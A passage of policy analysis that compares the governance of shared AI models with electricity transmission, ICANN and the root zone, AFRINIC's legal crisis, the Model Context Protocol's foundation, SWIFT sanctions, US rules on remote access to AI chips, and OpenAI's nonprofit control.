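OpenAI's purchase then fell through. On 11 July, Google confirmed that it had hired Windsurf's chief executive, VentureBeat reported. Cognition, which makes Devin and was already an Anthropic customer, bought what remained of the company. Cognition told its staff that Windsurf, which had lost access to Claude when it seemed about to join a rival developer, again had full access to the latest Claude models. TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI's model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025) describes the renewed partnership.

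### Equal access to AI models

In a Brookings Institution commentary, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) use Windsurf as an example of what the law should prevent. They would bar model developers from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality, from cutting off customers because they compete with them, and from using customers' data to copy those customers' products. Developers could still sell their own applications. Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the EU's Digital Markets Act already has similar rules for large platforms, but that the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI.

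Their proposal resembles Order 888. They quote Kaplan's remark about OpenAI but leave out the shortage of computing power, which a law would have to deal with. If a developer can't serve everyone, someone has to decide whose requests wait.

Narechania and Sitaraman go further in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They would consider structural separation as well as equal-access rules. Like the strictest European option, separation would remove the developer's motive to favour its own applications. They want rules in place beforehand because antitrust cases take years and deal with one company at a time. FERC's experience with complaints supports them on this point.

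That experience also suggests equal-access rules would be hard to enforce. If a rival coding tool gets slower answers than Claude Code, the rival's maker can't easily tell whether Anthropic slowed it down or the servers were busy. Kaplan gave his reasons openly, but a developer with a legal duty of equal treatment might mention only the shortage of chips.

Equal prices might not help much either. Suppose a developer raises its API price by $5 per task for everyone. A rival's costs rise by $5 per task, but the developer's own tool pays the extra $5 to the developer, which is no worse off overall. FERC limits this problem on the grid by regulating the price of transmission itself.

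An AI version of Order 2000 would put an independent body in charge of access to the developer's servers. That body would see how much capacity was free, decide who could use it and set the order of the queue. The developer would still own the weights and collect payment for their use.

### Where a model differs from a power line

A megawatt-hour is the same whichever station produced it, so a grid operator can decide who uses a line without changing what the customer receives. A model's answers depend on its training, model specification and system prompt. Unlike a grid operator, the independent body would influence what millions of people read if it controlled these.

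If the developer kept control of the model's behaviour, it could still favour its own products. It could train the model to work especially well with the commands and file formats of its own coding tool, and a rule about access to servers would not prevent that. Refusals also make it harder to separate control of behaviour from control of access, because training a model to decline a task both sets a rule for its behaviour and denies customers a service.

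The gains might also be smaller than on the grid. Some of the savings Cicala found probably came from coordinating areas that had operated separately, but a shared model usually has one main operator already. Windsurf could also offer its customers Gemini, whereas a town with one transmission line can't switch to another. If there were only one AGI project, companies like Windsurf would have few alternatives, and the case for independent control of access would be much stronger.

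### Investment and safety

Developers spend heavily on training partly because they expect to profit from their own applications. Grossman and Hart's account of ownership implies that a developer would invest less if it had to give up control over access. Regulators can set a fair return on a transmission line because it does a predictable job for decades. Setting one for a new model is harder because a rival may overtake it within months. If regulators guaranteed the cost of every training run, developers would have little reason to avoid wasteful ones. Covering only the successful runs would require a return high enough to make up for the failures.

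Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the present structure holds back innovation, because fewer companies are likely to build on a developer's models if the developer also sells applications. The early years of open access on the grid offer some evidence for both sides. By 1999, companies had proposed or begun about 30,000 MW of new power stations in the north-eastern US and eastern Canada, almost all of it from independent firms. But ten-year plans for new American transmission lines were well below those made five years earlier. Open access seems to have encouraged investment by the lines' users more than by their owners, although the industry was changing in many other ways at the time.

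The safety objection is that a developer might hesitate to cut off a customer who is using its model to write malware, or to limit a dangerous model to people it has vetted, if every refusal could lead to a discrimination case. Ramzanali and Wheeler would ban only unjust discrimination, so a restriction that the developer also applied to its own products would presumably be lawful. Grid operators also have strong emergency powers and can order a station to cut its output.

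But a company can also use safety as an excuse. The utility Cinergy told FERC that owners of lines could cite reliability to hide attempts to protect their own sales. One solution would be to let a developer cut off a customer immediately, then require the developer to justify the decision to a regulator. This would stop a dangerous customer in time, but it would protect an innocent one less, because the review could come too late. Windsurf lost its model access, its buyer and its chief executive in about six weeks, and a regulator would probably have needed longer than that just to collect documents.

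## The bodies that set rules for internet addresses and AI connections

The bodies that coordinate the internet run hardly any lines, unlike an electricity grid operator, which runs lines that someone else owns. Thousands of companies, universities and governments own the cables and servers. They can exchange traffic only because they agree on what certain names and numbers mean, and a few organisations keep the official lists of those names and numbers.

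A domain name such as example.org has to lead to the same website from anywhere. Unrelated networks can't use the same public IP address, the number that tells other networks where to deliver data. Programs also need to use the same protocol codes. For example, a browser requests a secure web page on port 443, and would normally get no answer from a server that listens for such requests on another port.

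When someone types example.org into a browser, their internet provider looks up the site's IP address. Unless it has stored the answer, it asks a root server where to find the servers for .org. A .org server then directs it to the servers for example.org, which supply the address. The root servers work from a short list called the root zone, which contains every top-level domain (.org, .com, .uk) and the servers responsible for it. If someone deleted .uk from the list, every name ending in .uk would stop working as stored answers expired, even though the websites' own computers were still running.

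Anyone can publish a different list, but it would be little use unless nearly everyone adopted it. If two lists were in use, the same name might take one person to a bank and another to a fraudster. Competition therefore can't easily limit the power of whoever keeps the accepted list.

### Four jobs in different hands

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit, coordinates the system. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) require it to follow policies that businesses, engineers, users and other affected groups develop together, with advice from governments. It may not regulate what websites publish. It also may not compete with the registries its policies affect, which is a form of structural separation.

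Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an ICANN affiliate, has kept the central registers since October 2016, according to Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016). Engineers still call this work the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority.

PTI sends changes to the root zone to Verisign, which also runs .com. Verisign checks them, adds a cryptographic signature and publishes the root zone at least once a day, as its executive Kane explains in *Verisign and ICANN Renew Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement*. It has done this since 1993, and Murphy (2024) reports in *Verisign gets eight more years running the root* that the contract runs for another eight years from October 2024. ICANN's *Root Zone Maintainer Agreement (RZMA)* describes the fee as nominal.

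Twelve independent organisations run the root servers that answer the public's requests. The servers operate under 13 identities, A to M, and Verisign runs two of them.

Verisign could technically drop one of the other operators from the file. But on a network engineers' mailing list, drc (2024) argued that ICANN, PTI and Verisign all lack the authority to do so. The file is also public, so engineers around the world would soon notice an improper change. An AI developer's customers can't inspect a change to its model's weights in the same way.

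### The end of the US government's contract

Until 2016, ICANN kept the registers under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which also approved each change to the root zone before Verisign published it. The department could credibly threaten to give the contract to someone else. In March 2012 it found that no bid for the next contract met its requirements, and ICANN won the contract that July only after a second round of bidding.

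The department announced in March 2014 that it would hand over its role. On 9 June 2016, it found that the internet community's plan met its conditions, according to *Update on the IANA Transition* (2016) by NTIA, the agency in charge of the contract. Four US states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block it. The contract expired on 1 October, according to ICANN's announcement, *Stewardship of IANA Functions Transitions to Global Internet Community* (Jett, 2016).

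Someone still had to be able to discipline ICANN, and the plan gave that job to an "Empowered Community" of five groups. They represent the regional address registries, the managers of country-code domains, those with an interest in generic domains such as .com, ordinary internet users, and governments. ICANN's *Annex 04* (2016) lists the seven powers proposed for the community, including the power to reject budgets and ordinary bylaw changes, approve changes to the most important bylaws, and remove one director or the entire board.

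Four of the five groups must normally agree to recall the board, and only the president, whose job comes with a seat, would stay. Every other director has to sign a letter of resignation before taking office, which takes effect automatically on removal. The community can also go to court to enforce its rights. The groups already have chairs, procedures and regular meetings, while Berle and Means's scattered shareholders had a vote but no practical way to organise.

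They seem never to have used their power to recall a board, but they do receive notice of smaller decisions. In May 2026, the Number Resource Organization, which represents the regional address registries, relayed notice that ICANN's board had approved a pause in ICANN's Specific Reviews, periodic examinations of matters such as its accountability. The community has the right to reject such a change.

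The community can also move the naming work away from PTI, but the process is slow. A review team must recommend the move, and the councils for country-code and generic domains must each approve it by a supermajority. ICANN's board must then approve it too, and can refuse only with 11 of its 16 votes. A new working group can then invite bids and choose another operator, but its choice needs the same approvals. If the choice is approved, ICANN must sign a contract with the new operator and pay for the move. If the board refuses, the community can make it reconsider but can't overrule it, except by replacing the directors.

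The agreement for protocol codes is simpler, since either side can end it with six months' notice. ICANN also gave the IANA trademarks and web address to a separate trust in 2016, so that a successor could keep using them.

Replacing the operator is realistic because the registers are small and mostly public. A successor could start from a copy, and most people online would not notice the change. To take over a shared AI model, a successor would need the secret weights and enough data centres to run them, so a right to replace the operator would be of little use without both.

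In 2022, after Russia's invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's .ru domain, an early test of ICANN's independence. ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the internet working. But Ukraine had no legal authority over ICANN, so the refusal doesn't show whether ICANN could resist California, which has that authority.

### The attempt to sell .org

The Internet Society, an American nonprofit, owns the Public Interest Registry, which runs .org. In November 2019 it agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Charities and other organisations had registered more than ten million .org names, and ICANN had removed the cap on .org prices that summer.

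Many charities feared higher prices and pressure to take down controversial websites. Ethos offered to limit price rises to an average of 10% a year for eight years, which would still have let the price more than double (1.1⁸ = 2.14). It also offered an advisory council with a veto over some policies.

The Internet Society owned the registry but needed ICANN's consent to complete the sale, because the registry's contract required it for a change of control. On 15 April 2020, California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged ICANN to refuse. His office supervises nonprofits incorporated in the state, including ICANN, and he said the office would take whatever action was necessary to protect the nonprofit community. ICANN's board refused on 30 April, objecting that the registry would have to serve investors and carry $360 million of debt.

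The board might have refused anyway after months of protest. But Becerra had a legal hold over ICANN that the protesters lacked, and neither his authority nor the consent clause came from the 2016 reforms. The Empowered Community has to approve a sale of ICANN's own main assets, but the .org registry belonged to someone else. The result protected charities worldwide, yet it depended partly on an official who answered only to Californians. (State attorneys general later used similar powers over OpenAI.)

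### AFRINIC in the courts of Mauritius

ICANN distributes IP addresses through five regional registries. AFRINIC, a nonprofit company in Mauritius, serves Africa and the Indian Ocean and has 2,625 members, according to its public relations manager, Otieno (2026), in *Who manages the infrastructure powering Africa’s digital future?*

The older kind of IP address, IPv4, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, so unused blocks have become valuable. From 2013, AFRINIC, Africa's internet address registry, allocated 6,291,456 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company controlled by the businessman Lu Heng. At an illustrative $20 each, they would be worth about $126 million. CircleID's *China and the Geopolitics of Africa’s 6.2 Million IPv4 Addresses* explains that AFRINIC's standard contract gives holders a right to use addresses, limited by need, rather than ownership of them. The American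 registry concluded that networks outside Africa were using most of Cloud Innovation's addresses, which the company disputes.

AFRINIC accused Cloud Innovation of breaching its contract and moved to enforce the contract in March 2021. The company won an order that stopped AFRINIC from taking the addresses back, and it filed more than 25 lawsuits, according to allAfrica's *Reconstitution urgente d'un conseil d'administration pour Afrinic Ltd*. One motion froze AFRINIC's bank accounts.

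AFRINIC's chief executive left in November 2022, and its board stopped functioning. On 12 September 2023, at Cloud Innovation's request, the Supreme Court of Mauritius appointed a receiver, an official who takes charge of a troubled company. ICANN (2023) listed the receiver's main tasks as maintaining the status quo, organising a board election and getting a new chief executive appointed. AFRINIC appealed against the receiver's appointment, but the judges found that its lawyers had no right to represent it because their authority came from the chief executive who had left.

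A board election in June 2025 made matters worse. The Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC’s Governance Turmoil?* (2025) describes a fight for control of the board, in which challengers feared that people with ties to Cloud Innovation sat on the nominating committee. The receiver annulled the election, and the court set a new deadline of 30 September, according to the South African internet providers' association ISPA (2025). In July, Cloud Innovation asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC. ICANN replied in an open letter that registries hold internet numbers in public trust and can't manage them for the benefit of a single member or creditor.

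AFRINIC's members finally elected a board in September 2025. The receiver applied to end the receivership on 8 October, according to a joint statement with the new board, but was still in the role more than a year later. CircleID's *Who Still Governs Africa's Internet Resources?* argues that the receivership, which was supposed to restore normal governance, has become a central part of the crisis.

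The parties are also fighting over who counts as a member. In October 2026, Cloud Innovation's name appeared on AFRINIC's official company register, and the receiver demanded its removal. Members on this register can have company-law rights to vote and appoint directors (Nkosi, 2026, *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*). Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of 11 June 2025 to add it to the register. AFRINIC points to a ruling eight days later that called the company simply a "resource member", which AFRINIC regards as a different status.

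The court has not decided whether to dissolve AFRINIC. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry* predicts that the case will return to court in February 2027, based mainly on what an unnamed judge said. AFRINIC's new chief executive, Mike Silber, is due to start on 1 January.

ICANN had little power to intervene. When the dispute began, the global rules for recognising regional registries had no procedure for removing one. ICANN also needed the court's permission to join the dissolution case, which it got on 14 May 2026 (AFRINIC, 2026). CircleID's *The Cavalry Has Finally Arrived* notes that a registry is legally a local company, but the whole internet relies on its work. A trust or foundation that controlled a shared AI model would have the same weakness, because it too would have to be incorporated somewhere.

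The internet in Africa kept running, because a registry records who holds each address but doesn't carry traffic. Networks that needed new addresses to expand did suffer, especially small ones. An AI developer with frozen bank accounts might be unable to pay for its data centres, and then every product built on its models would stop working.

### Standards that nobody has to adopt

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has even less formal power than ICANN. It has no members and owns no networks. Anyone can join its mailing lists, propose a standard or object to one. The chair of a working group judges whether the participants have reached "rough consensus", which means the group has dealt with the serious objections even if some people still disagree. The IETF then publishes the standard free of charge for anyone to implement.

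Companies follow these standards because their products wouldn't otherwise work with everyone else's. But they can put off adopting a standard that costs money and brings little immediate benefit. The IETF published IPv6, which has far more addresses than IPv4, in the 1990s, but many networks still depend on IPv4, which is why Cloud Innovation's addresses are worth fighting over.

Critics object that large technology companies supply most of the active participants. Writing a standard can take years of meetings. A network equipment maker can pay engineers to attend, but a charity or small provider usually can't. The IETF treats participants as individuals and allows no more than two people from one employer to be voting members of the committee that picks its leaders. This limit prevents one company from filling the committee with its employees, but it doesn't help those who can't afford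 to take part.

A large company can also put its own design into use before proposing it as a standard. Google built QUIC, a faster way to carry web traffic, and tested it between its Chrome browser and its own servers before bringing it to the IETF. Other companies' engineers then spent years reworking it, and the IETF published the result in 2021. Google didn't get everything it wanted, but few others could have started with a test on that scale.

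### The Model Context Protocol

AI applications need a common way to reach other software. If ten applications each need a separate connector for each of 100 tools, developers must build 1,000 connectors. With a common standard, each application and each tool needs only one connector, for a total of 110.

Anthropic published such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in 2024. Suppose the travel company from the earlier example builds an MCP server, a small program that connects AI applications to its booking system. The server sends an AI application a list of available actions, such as finding a booking or changing a date, and the details each action requires. The application gives this list to the model. When the model chooses an action, the application sends the request to the server and gives the result to the model.

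SD Times' *Linux Foundation forms Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 MCP servers by December 2025. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had all adopted the protocol, so Anthropic's rivals depended on a standard Anthropic owned.

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic transferred the Model Context Protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation (2025). OpenAI and the payments company Block each contributed a project too. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes the foundation as a directed fund within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects.

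Companies pay to join the Agentic AI Foundation at different levels. The eight platinum members get seats on the governing board, full voting rights, and a say over budgets and new projects, according to The Stack. DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists them as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five of the eight sell their own AI models.

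In February 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) added 18 gold members, including Huawei and JPMorgan Chase, and 79 silver members. Its new board chair, David Nalley, works for Amazon Web Services. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026) presents the 97 new members as a sign of enthusiasm for open governance. But the platinum members' guaranteed seats matter more for control than the number of members.

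MCP's maintainers kept control of technical decisions after the transfer, so the board doesn't write the protocol. At that time, the project's rules gave a veto to its lead maintainers, who came from Anthropic. Anthropic therefore gave up more of its ownership than of its influence.

The members could still shape the protocol to suit large developers, much as PJM's members protected their own interests in the electricity market. However, MCP's specification and code are open, so a group that disliked the foundation's decisions could continue with its own version. It would then have to persuade others to adopt that version, just as anyone who publishes a rival root zone must.

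### What a common connector does for customers

MCP makes it easier to change models. If the travel company moves from Claude to Gemini, it can keep the MCP server that connects to its booking system, though it still has to do other work, such as retesting prompts. MCP saves the most work for companies with many tools to connect.

A common connector doesn't guarantee access to any particular model. It could have made Windsurf's move to Gemini easier, but it would not have obliged Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. An AI application's owner can also decide which MCP servers its users may connect.

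The foundation also has no say over how a model behaves, because MCP covers only the messages between an application and a tool. Suppose a model's developer owns a flight-search service, and the model can reach both that service and a competitor's through MCP. The developer could train the model to choose its own service whenever the two offered similar flights. Both connections would comply with the standard, and the competitor might see only that it received few requests.

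## SWIFT, a network that banks own and governments can close

The Model Context Protocol is a standard for messages, and each company runs its own connections. SWIFT, which banks use to send each other payment instructions, sets a standard and also runs the network that carries the messages. Its member banks own it, but governments have repeatedly decided who may use it.

### Messages between banks

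SWIFT carries payment messages but doesn't hold money. Suppose a Turkish importer owes a German supplier €50,000. The importer's bank takes the money from the importer's account, then sends a SWIFT message telling a Frankfurt bank, where it keeps euros of its own, to pay the supplier €50,000 from them. If SWIFT disconnected the Turkish bank, the bank would still have its euros in Frankfurt but would have to send the instruction some other way. According to the Ukrainian news report *Нові санкції ЄС*, payments then become very slow, staff have to process them by hand, and the other channels are less secure.

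Banks used to send these instructions by telegram and telex. In the 1970s, the New York bank that became Citibank developed its own electronic system, and its competitors worried about depending on it. A group of European and American banks founded SWIFT in 1973 as a shared alternative, according to *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019). They put its headquarters near Brussels to avoid choosing between New York and London. About 500 firms in 22 countries used the network in 1977. By 2016, it served some 11,000 institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year.

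SWIFT is a cooperative under Belgian law and has about 2,400 shareholders. Members must hold shares in proportion to what they pay for network services, much as Intelsat tied its members' votes to their use of the satellites. The board has 25 directors. Members in each of the six countries with the most shares may propose two, those in each of the next ten may propose one, and those in all the other countries may propose three between them.

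The European Central Bank and the central banks of 11 large economies oversee SWIFT, led by the central bank of Belgium. They mainly check that the network is secure and reliable. A wider forum, set up in 2012, included the Bank of Russia, but membership gave it no way to keep Russian banks connected in 2022.

A bank that dislikes this arrangement will find it hard to leave SWIFT. One connection to the network reaches all 11,000 institutions, which would need about 60 million separate links to connect every pair directly. No bank needs to reach all the others, but one that left would have to persuade the banks it deals with to adopt the same alternative. In 1997, after SWIFT had refused to connect the French post office, the European Commission found that SWIFT had a monopoly on international payment messages. SWIFT changed its membership rules, and even more institutions came to depend on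 it.

### American access to the records

In 1992, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was like a telephone company and that investigators should ask the banks. It resisted similar requests for most of the decade.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used administrative subpoenas to order SWIFT to hand over records. No judge reviewed the subpoenas, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Secretly Tracks Global Bank Data* reported when newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. SWIFT had little room to refuse because it kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia, but it did negotiate limits. SWIFT (2007) said that the Treasury could search the data only for terrorism investigations and that SWIFT's own auditors reviewed every search.

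Belgium's privacy commission first found that SWIFT had broken European data protection law, then concluded in 2008 that it had complied with Belgian law. In early 2010, SWIFT stopped sending messages between European banks through its American centre, according to SWIFT's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*. The US could no longer get those messages with a subpoena in Virginia, and signed an agreement with the EU that June.

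Under the agreement, Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each American request for data held in Europe. Independent overseers, one of them appointed by the European Commission, can block individual searches. Moving the records had given European governments a say in American access to them, which SWIFT's European owners had never had.

### The two exclusions of Iranian banks

In January 2012, an American campaign group accused SWIFT of helping Iran pay for its nuclear programme. A US Senate committee then approved a proposal to allow sanctions on SWIFT if it kept Iranian banks connected. The EU, which had its own worries about the programme, acted first. Its Regulation 267/2012 banned companies such as SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list.

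As a Belgian company, SWIFT could not lawfully refuse. SWIFT (2012) called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented" and disconnected the banks on 17 March. Iran's main financial institutions, including its central bank, lost access to the network. Regaining access became one of Iran's priorities in the nuclear negotiations. The EU removed many of the banks from its list in January 2016, and SWIFT then reconnected them.

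In 2018, President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement and reimposed American sanctions. The EU opposed the sanctions, and its blocking statute prohibited European companies from complying with them. On 2 November, the US Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that SWIFT must disconnect the Iranian banks on the American list "as soon as technologically feasible" or risk sanctions, according to bne IntelliNews' *SWIFT suspends Iranian banks’ use of interbank transfer network*.

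A 2012 American law let the Treasury carry out this threat without damaging the network, which American banks also needed. As the advocacy group FDD (2018) pointed out, the Treasury could sanction SWIFT's directors or the banks they represented instead of SWIFT itself. Any large bank that lost access to dollars would suffer at once. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Not very SWIFT* (2018), the directors could have sued for their losses under the blocking statute, but the case would probably have taken a long time.

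SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks on 5 November. Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018) reports that SWIFT gave only one reason, the stability and integrity of the global financial system. SWIFT still says that it must follow EU law and can't choose whose sanctions to apply. But no EU law required this suspension, and the timing suggests that SWIFT acted because of the American threat. Because banks owned SWIFT, the US had more people and companies to threaten.

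### The exclusion of Russian banks

SWIFT is freer to refuse a demand when nobody can back it with law or sanctions. In 2014, it responded publicly to calls to disconnect Israel and Russia, and it disconnected neither (SWIFT, 2014).

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned financial messaging services for the Russian banks it listed and any Russian company those banks mostly owned. SWIFT again could not legally refuse. SWIFT (2022) reports that it disconnected seven Russian institutions on 12 March and others on 14 June. *Нові санкції ЄС* says that Russian traffic on the network fell to a small fraction of its earlier level.

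The EU has since widened the ban. By its 21st sanctions package, adopted in 2026, it had blocked 94 banks, about half of Russia's total, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *EU imposes sanctions on 33 Russian banks with SWIFT ban*. It spared Gazprombank to let some lawful trade continue. On 23 November, the European Commission proposed removing about 60 more banks. All 27 member states would have to approve the proposal, according to UA.News' *The EU Will Disconnect Another 60 Russian Banks from SWIFT* (2026).

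The EU also punishes banks outside Russia that help it get around the ban. It added a Chinese bank to its list of these banks for continuing to use Mir, a Russian payment system, and removed an Azerbaijani bank after the bank disconnected from Russian systems. A country that has lost access to the main network may therefore struggle to find partners for an alternative.

### Farrell and Newman's theory

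Farrell and Newman argue that global networks tend to develop a few hubs, because newcomers join where everyone else already is. Companies build the hubs to save money, but a government with authority over a hub can use it to collect the information that passes through. They call this the "panopticon effect", after a prison design in which a guard can watch every inmate. The government can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

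This power goes further than an ordinary trade embargo. With an embargo alone, the US and the EU would have closed only their own markets, and Iran could have turned to other trading partners. By closing SWIFT to Iranian banks, they also disrupted Iran's payments to countries that had imposed no sanctions.

A government also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT with the internet, where much of the world's data passes through American companies. The US could make those companies hand over data on foreigners, but it had no comparable legal power to order them to cut off other countries. It also thought an open internet served its interests. The EU has authority over SWIFT but acts less easily than the US because its members have to agree.

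The power is weak if the target has alternatives. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, which many countries sell and no single hub controls. Using the power also gives other countries a reason to build alternatives. Farrell and Newman think the greatest risk to the US is losing its European allies, who control important hubs or could build their own. So far, even these allies have struggled to build one. Britain, France and Germany set up a channel called INSTEX in 2019 for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction before it closed in 2023.

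### China's alternative

China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) opened in 2015 with 19 direct participants. By the end of August 2026 it had 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants, and nearly 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions used it for payments, according to 经济日报's *规模稳步增长，服务更多场景* (2026). It handled 182.8 trillion yuan (about $27.4 trillion) in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Bloomberg calculations cited in Báo Mới's *Giao dịch nhân dân tệ qua hệ thống thanh toán* (2026).

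CIPS processes payments only in yuan, while SWIFT carries messages about payments in any currency. According to the French bank Natixis, in etnet's *【聚焦人幣】法國外貿銀行* (2026), 89% of CIPS's participants would have trouble using it if they lost SWIFT, because they are indirect participants and have to use SWIFT to send instructions to a direct participant. Natixis also doubts that sanctions evasion explains CIPS's recent growth, because yuan payments through SWIFT rose at the same time.

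A backup can be valuable before it is used much. An economist at Standard Chartered told Bloomberg that the growing number of CIPS participants may matter more than the amount they send, because they could move payments there if they needed to. Other alternatives to SWIFT are at an earlier stage. HK01's *人民幣跨境支付系統再擴張 覆蓋全球192個國家及地區* (2026) reports that 26 financial institutions have agreed to join China's digital yuan system directly and the BRICS group of emerging economies is discussing links between its members' payment systems.

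### Access to AI chips

On 19 November 2026, the US began to control remote access to AI computing in a similar way. American rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. A new Commerce Department rule requires a licence for such rentals above a certain amount of computing power. It covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another restricted country, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

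The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each calculation. An Nvidia H100 scores roughly 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. Frontier developers use many times that number of chips.

A Malaysian company needs American permission to start renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, even if it bought the chips lawfully and they never leave its data centre in Malaysia. Operators that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also applies to computing used to train or supply models for the restricted companies.

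American authority here comes from the technology in the chips, regardless of who owns the data centre. Officials will decide licence applications case by case, so they can allow one customer and refuse another. They may also learn more about the market, because chip suppliers have to ask whether a data centre's customers are Chinese-owned, and the Commerce Department expects suppliers to keep records of the answers. Both effects that Farrell and Newman found in SWIFT could therefore appear in computing.

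The rule's legal basis is less secure than the EU's authority over SWIFT. The Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill that would have given it explicit authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites this as a sign that the department thought it needed a new law. The rule also gives China another reason to make its own chips. Farrell and Newman describe how an American ban on supplies to the Chinese company ZTE had already led China to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips.

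### Ownership and jurisdiction for a shared model

SWIFT has thousands of owners, but their votes could not keep the Iranian or Russian banks connected. Selling shares in an AI model to thousands of companies, or to a hundred countries, would probably give them no more protection from a government with authority over the operator, its data centres or its chips. MacAskill's plan would put half of the project's data centres in the United States.

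Competition between developers offers less protection than their number suggests, because many of them answer to the same government. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive 95% of companies' spending on model APIs. The concentration index is about 4,100 when calculated by company, but at least 9,025 (95²) when calculated by home country. The Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic alone, but a single change in American law could affect all three. Customers could still turn to Chinese models.

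A government with authority over a shared model might also learn more than the US learned from SWIFT. A payment message contains names, an account and an amount, while a request to a model may contain a medical record or a draft contract. The government could also order the developer to give some users worse answers, which they might never notice, whereas a bank knows when SWIFT has disconnected it.

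Supporters of government control can reply that it serves purposes most people share. The US Treasury says in *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Questions and Answers* that it had passed more than 160,930 leads from SWIFT's records to European authorities by the end of 2022, and that the programme had helped uncover planned attacks. The number of leads doesn't show how many attacks they prevented, but joint reviews with the EU also found the programme valuable. The sanctions on Russian banks are public regulations that elected governments agreed to. If SWIFT's owners had the final say, banks would decide whether to keep serving a country at war, and some would profit from doing so. Similarly, few people would want a model's customers to vote on whether a terrorist group could keep its account.

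This argument is strongest where several governments have to agree and someone can check how they use the power, as in the 2010 agreement on SWIFT's records. It is much weaker for 2018, when SWIFT did what one government wanted despite the law of its home jurisdiction. The EU could order SWIFT to disconnect a bank but could not make it keep one connected. A country that shared an AI model with the US could face the same problem. Its best protection would be a copy of the weights and enough computing power at home to run them, though most of the suitable chips would still contain American technology.

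## OpenAI, a company run by a charity and owned mostly by investors

SWIFT's member banks had votes but could not resist pressure from governments. OpenAI's directors were in a similar position in November 2023. They had full legal control of the company but could not resist its employees and investors, who had no votes.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money. Investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit. On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

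Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. It offered jobs to Altman and to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow him, and the offer was credible because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Many also had money at stake, since they hoped to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and some considered suing. If the employees had left, the directors would have kept the model weights but had almost nobody to run or improve them. Late on 21 November they agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

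### The 2025 agreement

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The company would become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would fund charitable work in areas such as health and education. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities. Under pressure from both, OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025 and completed the revised version on 28 October. Under the revised plan, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would still control the company, now OpenAI Group PBC. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments Delaware obtained in return for not objecting.

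The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the fullest public version of the terms. The foundation holds "Class N" shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also dismiss them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with some exceptions, create other shares that carry votes for directors.

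On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. On other matters, such as prices or lobbying, they can weigh the two against each other, as the directors of any public benefit corporation do.

A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board has "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security measures. It can order precautions, and it can halt the release of a model even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. When OpenAI (2024) created the committee, it could only make recommendations to the board, and Altman was a member. Its current chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors get.

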